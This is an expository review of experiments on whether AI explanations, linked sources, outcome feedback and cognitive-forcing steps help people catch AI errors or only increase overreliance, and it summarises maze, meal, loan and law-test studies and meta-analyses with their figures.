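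Arguments might have more influence on people who cannot judge the answer for themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct. Some also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. Others saw a summary of the trace, or an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer.

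| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| With the full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| With an explanation defending the answer | 75% | 58% |

Palod and colleagues call the traces and explanations "persuasive but not informative". That may be too strong, judging by the figures in the right-hand column, which are derived from the accuracy they report. The full trace and the defence raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by 2 to 5, so participants may have learned a little from them. Each group had only 25 people, which is too few to establish whether they did. Even in the group with the largest gain, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

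*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation, which lets people ask about whatever puzzles them, is a better way to explain AI recommendations. The 306 participants first judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their answer. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard offering five kinds, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat window. One chat followed a script, another followed a script that also referred to the person's stated reasons for their first answer, and the last used a language model.

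| | Switched when the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four explanation methods made people much less likely to keep a right answer, and the language model had the largest effect. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who had talked to the language model were also the worst at naming the features that had most influenced the AI, even though they had spent the longest on the task. According to He and colleagues, this is due to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works much better than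 they do. If so, asking users whether an explanation was clear will not reveal the problem.

The exact rates at which people kept a right answer are less reliable than the pattern, because each person's rate depends on very few decisions. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations and would have disagreed with only some of them. But the gap between 57% without explanations and 11% with the language model is too large to be due to chance.

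### Right recommendations with wrong reasons

An explanation can be wrong even when the recommendation is right. Feature-attribution methods only approximate what a model does, and a language model can reach the right answer and then justify it badly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises an experiment on such cases. Most participants who saw a flawed explanation for a right decision tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in the text, and combining a wrong image with wrong text could mislead people further. People were more likely to question the decision when the image and the text contradicted each other.

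A study that scores only final decisions would count most of these cases as successes because the person accepted a correct recommendation, even though they may also have come to believe something false. A doctor who accepts a correct finding of cancer but also the wrong location could biopsy healthy tissue. A trainee who learns from the AI's reasons could apply a false one to the next patient, for whom the AI's answer may be wrong.

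People taught to reject any recommendation with a bad explanation would reject some correct ones. In the British screening study, they would have dismissed the cancers for which the AI had marked the wrong place. In the earlier example, recommendations with unconvincing explanations were still right a third of the time. A bad explanation is a reason to look at the case again, but not in itself a reason to keep one's own answer. Designers can find out how strong a warning it is by checking how often recommendations with bad explanations were right in old cases.

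People may not notice a false explanation. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users saw either genuine explanations or unfaithful ones, which do not reflect how the model reached its answer. When they saw one explanation at a time, as they would in ordinary use, they rated both kinds as equally trustworthy.

### What the meta-analyses find

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task or on a handful of AI errors. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where people choose among fixed answers. Each study randomly assigned people to groups with and without explanations, or with and without any AI. The effects are standardised, so an effect of 1 is a difference as large as the typical spread between participants' scores.

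| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 0.09 |
| – in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| – in studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – in all but the high-risk studies | 0.07 (could be chance) |

Most of the benefit comes from the AI's recommendations and very little from the explanations. If participants' scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is just under one point. This may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. Common weaknesses were unclear random assignment, dropping participants after the experiment and having no analysis plan fixed in advance. Only four studies were at high risk of bias, so their figure of 0.28 is uncertain, but without them the overall effect is statistically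 indistinguishable from zero.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, worked examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone does not determine whether it helps, and suggests that its fit with the task matters more.

Vaccaro and colleagues instead examined whether explanations help account for when people and AI together outperform the better of the two. Explanations made no significant difference, but the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered a great deal. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 on the same kind of scale when people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the person or the AI is better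 at each part of a task.

That analysis is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's. It compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder problems, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. But the two analyses agree, and neither gives designers reason to expect that adding an explanation will improve decisions.

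### What these averages can hide

Explanations could produce a small average gain in accuracy just by persuading people to accept recommendations more often, even if people got no better at recognising errors. By the formula at the start of this section, a display that made people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation would add 0.9 points to their accuracy if the AI were 9 points more accurate than they were. The effect in Haag's analysis is about that size. Many of the pooled studies used an AI that was better than its users, but too few reported enough information to test whether the AI's accuracy affected the results.

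An average effect on accuracy near zero is just as ambiguous. It can mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations made them accept many more right recommendations and many more wrong ones. In a hospital, these would have very different consequences. The average also leaves out any time that explanations save or add. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) criticises earlier work for showing that people rely on AI too much without measuring whether a justification helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and proposes a score to measure this.

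Averages can also combine helpful explanations with harmful ones. In Haag's analysis, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies that chance would not produce. Vaccaro and colleagues found much more variation, could not explain most of it, and suspect that some features help only in combination. A re-analysis of their data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found better results where explanations came with outcome feedback.

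One recent experiment differs sharply from the average. In the LSAT task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw only the AI's predictions agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the right ones and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Persuasion cannot explain this, because it would have made people worse at recovering from errors. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so the benefit depended on something in the explanations themselves.

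## When an explanation helps people catch an error

People can use an explanation to catch an error if it makes the answer easier to check. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it helps people check the answer. In their view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. A justification that the model made up afterwards is therefore more useful than an accurate description of the model's workings if a person can check only the justification.

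### A route through a maze and a list of words

Suppose a person has to decide whether a maze has a way through. The AI's answer is yes, and it draws a route. Finding a route may take minutes, but following one takes seconds. If the route crosses no walls, the answer is right. Otherwise, the person can solve the maze themselves, so they spend real effort only where the AI has failed. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. They also cite research on human groups showing that one member with the right answer to a puzzle can persuade the others if the answer is easy to demonstrate.

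Highlighted text can help people catch an error when it contains evidence for the correct answer. If the question is when a treaty was signed, and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives the date, the reader can check the AI's answer against that sentence. By contrast, if an AI calls a hotel review fake and highlights the words that led it to that answer, the reader learns what influenced the model but still has to judge whether the review is fake.

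If people could recognise every wrong recommendation and never rejected a right one, then

*Accuracy with perfect checking* = p + (1 − p) × q

where p is the AI's accuracy and q is the person's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. Even a poor AI would then be of some use. In an example by Fok and Weld, an AI is right only 10% of the time. It raises the accuracy of someone who scores 80% alone to 82%, and of someone who scores 50% alone to 55%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who can solve 70% of the questions it gets wrong, accuracy reaches 94%. If the person recognises only half of the AI's errors, it reaches 87%.

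### Where checking is incomplete or impossible

Even in the maze, a route can prove that a solution exists but not that there is none. If the route crosses a wall, another may still work. The same explanation can also be useless for a different question. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

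However, an explanation need not be complete to be useful. Fok and Weld expect that showing 90% of a route would often be enough, since the person could easily finish it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. The gaps may have helped by making people think, so this result does not prove that partial explanations are easier to check.

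Feature attributions can sometimes reveal an obvious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But if an AI is wrong for a plausible reason, the highlighting won't expose the error. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, as with the mammograms that were correctly flagged but marked in the wrong place. A person who notices the bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch. People can't use an explanation to verify a prediction about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not yet happened. At best, they can check whether the estimate is reasonable.

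Example-based explanations are a difficult case for this theory. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based ones led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people achieve complementary performance. Yet similar past cases do not prove an answer the way a route through a maze does. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, but if any explanation that helps counts as verifiable, the theory becomes true by definition. Their evidence has a similar weakness, because they classified published experiments whose results were already known. A designer can test the theory by first measuring how quickly and accurately people can judge recommendations with a given explanation, then checking whether this predicts the quality of their decisions.

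### What a check costs and what it is worth

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often without realising it, and accept the recommendation if checking isn't worth the effort. Overreliance would then be partly a choice, which a designer could influence by changing how much effort checking takes or how much people gain from being right.

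A simple version of the calculation is

*Value of a check* = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × gain from catching it

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and the person earns $0.50 for each error they catch. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $0.50, or 5 cents. If the person values their time at $12 an hour, 10 seconds cost about 3 cents and 30 seconds cost 10 cents, so a check is worth making only if it takes less than 15 seconds.

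An explanation can make a check worthwhile by making it quicker or more reliable. If it let the check reveal every error, the check would be worth 10 cents, enough to justify spending 30 seconds on it. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the original check is worth only 1.25 cents, and people should skip it if it takes more than about 4 seconds. They would make fewer mistakes overall, but they would accept a larger share of the AI's errors.

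The person who checks may also gain much less from the check than others do. If each error costs an employer $50, the check in the first example is worth $5 to the employer, or 25 minutes of the worker's time. But a worker who gets $0.50 for catching the error still has no financial reason to spend more than 15 seconds on it.

### Testing the idea with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was simulated and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its recommendation. Others also saw the route highlighted on the maze or written as directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

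The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and zero means no difference.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting the route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighting the route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighting the route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
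| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Raising the bonus per correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighting clearly helped on the hard mazes, where it saved people the most work. Another of the five studies replicated this result with 114 new participants. Written directions helped no more than the recommendation alone at any difficulty, presumably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze.

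The evidence that highlighting helps *only* when the task is hard is weaker. On easy mazes, people rarely followed wrong recommendations even without highlighting, so there was little to improve. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected a benefit on the medium mazes but did not detect one, though the interval includes a substantial benefit.

To measure how much people would give up for an explanation, the study also had 76 participants choose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits but seeing its explanation as well. After each choice, the software adjusted the lower payment toward the amount at which the participant would find the two offers equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for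 a highlighted route than for written directions (10 to 28). People therefore gave up more credits for the explanations that saved them more effort.

In the most extreme design, the highlighted route turned from red to blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation, but that is a small group. Few real products could copy the design, because software that can detect the illegal step could reject the route. The ordinary highlighting was also unusually good, since it always showed a valid route when the AI was right and a visible mistake when the AI was wrong. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few methods that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task by hand, and that new ones may be needed.

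### Higher stakes without a better way to check

Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, found that people relied on an AI less carefully when more depended on their decisions, the opposite of what the bonus result suggests. In a simulated medical task, participants looked at X-rays of imaginary animals and diagnosed a bone disease if they saw at least two of four symptoms. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

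For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and participants could earn a bonus of up to £4.50 for high accuracy. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus was at most £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but were no more accurate, and they followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations.

The analysis included only 52 people, so the result needs repeating. It may differ from the maze result because someone who spends longer on a maze can trace the routes and be certain of the answer, while someone who looks longer at an ambiguous X-ray may remain just as unsure, and may then follow the AI to avoid being responsible for a serious mistake. In the formula, a larger gain from catching an error does not make checking more worthwhile if the check has no chance of revealing the error. Johnson's participants received no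 explanations, so the study does not show whether an easily checked explanation would have helped.

### Visual puzzles and law-test questions

The same kind of explanation may be easy to check in one task and hard in another. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared rationales on visual puzzles and on questions from the LSAT law-school test. Their participants were university students with science and engineering backgrounds, who earned money for each correct answer.

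In the first study, 27 students worked out the missing picture in a series of three-by-three grids. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's recommendation, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a rationale by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model now several generations old, or a heatmap from a different model. To make the heatmap, the researchers covered one small part of each picture at a time and measured how much the model's score for its answer changed.

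| | Alone | With the recommendation | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The recommendation made participants more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, a change that could be due to chance. With 27 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from the explanation.

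The other two studies gave each student one kind of display and ten difficult questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Each group had 20 people. Instead of an explanation, some students saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

| Shown with the recommendation | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on law-test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% |
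| Rationale by experts | not tested | 55.5% |
| Heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Probabilities for all answers | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw rationales had the lowest error recovery. They answered correctly on 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. They also followed more of the AI's correct recommendations, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. But on the law-test questions, the language model's rationales helped people both follow correct recommendations and recover from wrong ones. Error recovery was 47.5% with those rationales, 36.2% with expert rationales and 35.0% with probabilities.

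Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to how easily people can compare the explanation with the problem. Readers can check a written argument about a law-test question against the question's wording. To check one about a visual puzzle, they have to translate it into shapes and positions, much as the maze solvers had to translate written directions into a route.

The probabilities were also a more useful warning on the puzzles, where the model often spread them over several answers. On the law-test questions, the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Because the tasks, models, explanations and probabilities all differed, the experiments cannot show which difference mattered most.

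The puzzle study also included a rule for dividing the work between the AI and people. Software would accept the AI's answer when its highest probability was far enough above the second highest, and otherwise use the answer of a participant who had seen the probabilities. This rule would have produced 69.5% accuracy, better than any group achieved. But the researchers calculated that figure afterwards from existing answers, so the rule hasn't been tested with new users.

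Each group had 20 people, and each person received four wrong recommendations, so each recovery rate is based on 80 decisions about the same four questions. Different questions might have changed the ranking. Nobody answered the law-test questions without AI, so it is unclear how much any group gained over working alone. The researchers required students to know English well but did not test their English, and some may have found the rationales useful mainly for understanding the questions. The study also does not explain why the language model's rationales helped so much more than the experts' did. Bansal and colleagues had found no overall benefit from human-written rationales for questions from the same test.

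The paper's claims changed between versions. *The Persuasion Paradox* argued that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without consistently improving their accuracy, and reported a highly significant difference in error recovery on the puzzles. The later version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, concludes that no form of support is best for every task and reports that the difference in recovery on the puzzles was not statistically significant (p = .055). The law-test figures also need some caution because the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, though the large gain in accuracy is the more secure result.

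### Sources and visible contradictions

A link to a source gives people a direct way to check an AI's answer to a factual question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. The questions covered obscure facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Depending on the question, participants saw the AI's answer alone, with a rationale, with links to three sources, or with both.

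| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions were misleading. Adding a rationale increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The d-primes for these averages are about −0.33 for the answer alone, −0.17 with a rationale, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with a rationale and sources. Sources therefore improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though that ability remained poor.

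The display that leads to the most correct final answers depends on the AI's accuracy. If the rates in the table stayed the same, sources alone would be best for an AI that was right half the time, with 52.6% of final answers correct against 51.5% for sources with a rationale. Above an AI accuracy of about 57%, adding the rationale would be better. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, about 69% of final answers would be correct with sources alone and about 74% with the rationale added. People might well behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation shows why a test with equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers cannot by itself determine which display to use.

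Participants opened at least one linked source on only 26% of the questions that offered them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who opened a source spent about 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may arise because more careful people were more likely to open sources. The sources were also genuine and mostly accurate, whereas broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look well supported without helping anyone check it.

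Some rationales contradicted their own answers. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the rationale contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. This is encouraging because people could see the contradiction without outside research, but most still accepted the answers. Only three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. They suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them.

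### Learning from outcome feedback

People could also learn from experience which explanations tend to accompany errors, if they find out which recommendations were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for evidence of this in the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They noted which experiments gave participants outcome feedback, and compared how well people performed with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The effects are on the same standardised scale as in Haag's meta-analysis, and positive numbers mean complementary performance.

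| Experiments | Number of results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94) when people saw explanations, but there was no clear association when they did not. There is fairly strong evidence that people with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The evidence that people with both explanations and feedback did better than that is weak, because the interval includes zero and is based on only 24 results.

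Berger, Burton and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only when feedback allows people to learn how reliable the AI is. That goes further than their data, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, and only ten gave any. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or AI systems. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback but also chose an AI about as accurate as its users. Berger, Burton and colleagues repeated the analysis while adjusting for other known differences between studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change, but these adjustments cannot account for differences that nobody recorded.

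The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of adding an explanation, because it sets people who had explanations against the better of the person or the AI working alone. Those people might have done just as badly without explanations. An experiment that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback would measure that effect directly, with and without feedback. It would need to report results over time, since people can't benefit from feedback until they have received some. Only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed as they gained experience.

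Designers who train users on old cases can show the explanation again alongside the correct answer, so that users learn what a suspicious explanation looks like. This can work only if explanations for wrong recommendations tend to look different from those for right ones.

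## Cognitive forcing: making people think before they accept

An explanation that would expose an error doesn't help people who don't read it. When Kim and colleagues offered people links to sources, most people never opened one. Cognitive forcing adds a step meant to make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. Doctors developed the idea to guard against their own hasty diagnoses, years before anyone applied it to AI.

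### Origins in medical diagnosis

A forcing function is a feature of a workplace that makes a mistake difficult or impossible. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes forcing functions that range from strict controls to mere encouragement of the right choice. Among the strictest is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody there can give one to a patient by mistake. A cognitive forcing function is a rule that makes a doctor stop and consider other diagnoses before settling on one. Croskerry proposed such rules for emergency departments in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003).

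The rule can take several forms. A checklist takes the doctor through diagnoses or questions that are easy to forget. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause before the doctor commits to an answer. A doctor may also have to name another diagnosis and say why it does not fit. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains that doctors should consider alternatives early because the diagnoses they have in mind determine what they ask and how they interpret the replies. If they think of a disease late, they are less likely to detect it, even when evidence for it keeps arriving.

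Some emergency doctors avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, according to Croskerry and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to an interface that hides the AI's recommendation until the person has answered.

### The dual-process account

Cognitive forcing is based on the theory that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on familiar patterns and rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. People use System 1 for most decisions because it takes little effort and is usually right, and an expert's quick judgment is often excellent. But its shortcuts also produce predictable mistakes. A forcing step is meant to prompt people to use System 2 so they can catch these mistakes.

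Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos apply this account to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argue that people seldom make the effort to examine each explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence. If so, better explanations will achieve little until something makes people read them. A newer proposal, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, adds AI as a third system, since people can now hand a problem over without thinking about it in either way.

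A weakness of this account is that some mistakes come from missing knowledge. A doctor who has never learned about a disease will not diagnose it by thinking longer. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a continuing dispute among researchers over whether hasty thinking or gaps in knowledge cause more diagnostic errors.

The medical evidence for forcing is mixed. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) reported in their review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that such methods reduce errors in actual healthcare.

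A forcing step can fail to improve decisions. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which doctors and medical students worked through ten written cases, most of them built to trigger a particular bias. One group had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case before continuing. The checklist, based on the acronym SLOW, included prompts such as whether they were sure and what the worst case would be. This group solved an average of 2.8 cases, and the group without the checklist solved 3.1. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.94 cases to a gain of 0.45, which excludes the gain of about one case that the researchers had hoped for.

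The checklist group took 1,472 seconds in total and the others 1,359. That is only 11 seconds more per case, and the difference could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through the prompts. Yet doctors and students who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful, so users' approval is poor evidence that a forcing step works. About 300 people started the trial, but only 76 gave answers complete enough to analyse, which weakens its findings.

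### The meal experiment

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Its 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then had to choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour from another list of about ten.

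The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and recommended replacing a different one that contained few carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. A person who compared the listed ingredients with the photograph could therefore see that one was missing.

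Two versions of the interface showed all of this immediately, and one of them also gave a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Three other versions added a forcing step. In the answer-first version, participants made both choices alone, then saw the recommendation and its explanation and could change their answers. In the waiting version, the message "AI is processing the image" was shown for 30 seconds before the recommendation. In the on-request version, participants saw only the meal and the two menus unless they clicked "See AI's suggestion".

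The researchers had a reason for expecting each step to work. People who have already answered may want to know why the AI disagrees. People who have to wait may form a guess and then check the explanation against it. People who ask for a recommendation may pay more attention to it, and are less likely to resent it than advice they didn't ask for.

Each participant used two versions, assigned at random, and answered 12 scored questions with each. Three of the 12 recommendations were wrong. Some participants also completed a block with no AI. The table combines results from the two versions that had ordinary explanations and, separately, from the three that had forcing steps.

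| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |
| Chose the best replacement too, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose the best replacement too when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

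When the AI was wrong, people given ordinary explanations did 41 percentage points worse than people with no AI. Forcing steps recovered 19 of those points, but 48% of people still followed the AI's error.

### Why overall accuracy did not rise

Forcing steps more than tripled error recovery, yet people did about equally well overall with and without them. This is possible because three-quarters of the recommendations were correct. Judging by the averages in the table, when the recommendation was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing steps. Over 100 questions, that 5-point drop means 3.75 fewer right answers on the 75 questions with correct recommendations, while a 19-point gain on the other 25 adds 4.75. The net gain is one right answer, too small for this experiment to detect.

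The forcing steps apparently made people more selective about when to follow the AI, as well as more reluctant to follow it. If people had only become more reluctant, they would have had to ignore the AI on nearly half of the questions to raise error recovery from 8% to 27%. They would then have lost much of its help when it was right, and their overall accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, rather than the 57% observed. These estimates are rough because they combine rounded averages and assume that people who ignored the AI would have done as well as those who worked without it.

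The experiment cannot show which of the three steps is best. It found no significant differences among them, but only about 44 people used each version, and each person saw just three wrong recommendations.

Two features of the experiment probably favoured forcing. Participants could spot the AI's mistake by looking briefly at the photograph. The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for choosing, more than 55% of the time, to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. Excluding careless participants is normal in online research, but an organisation that adds a forcing step to its software cannot exclude employees who click without looking.

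### Usability and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate each version from 1 to 5. Participants found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the AI slightly less with the forcing versions (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though these two differences could be due to chance. They rated the task as equally difficult with both.

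The correlations are a clearer sign of a trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the versions they trusted and liked least.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with four questions and divided participants at the median score.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary | Low: forcing |
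|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the best replacement too when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people with a high need for cognition and, because those people already do better at the task, could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this depends on the measure. On the complete answer, the gain was 9 points for the high group and 3 for the low group, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. On finding the ingredient, the gains were nearly equal, at 21 and 17 points. An effect that is statistically significant in one group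 but not in another may still be the same size in both, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

People with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing versions less than the others, although they benefited from forcing at least as much as people with a low need for cognition did. People with a low need for cognition rated both kinds about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter steps to people who are less inclined to think hard, since they may need them more and seem not to mind.

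One stricter design shows the explanation but no recommendation, so people must draw the conclusion themselves. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier research found that this design, too, benefits people with a high need for cognition more than it benefits others. Withholding the recommendation may therefore not be the way to help people with a lower need for cognition.

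People's tolerance for friction also depends on the setting. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in healthcare and law to put up with it, but says that people typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions. The online workers in the meal experiment, by contrast, had to finish the task to be paid.

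### Partial explanations

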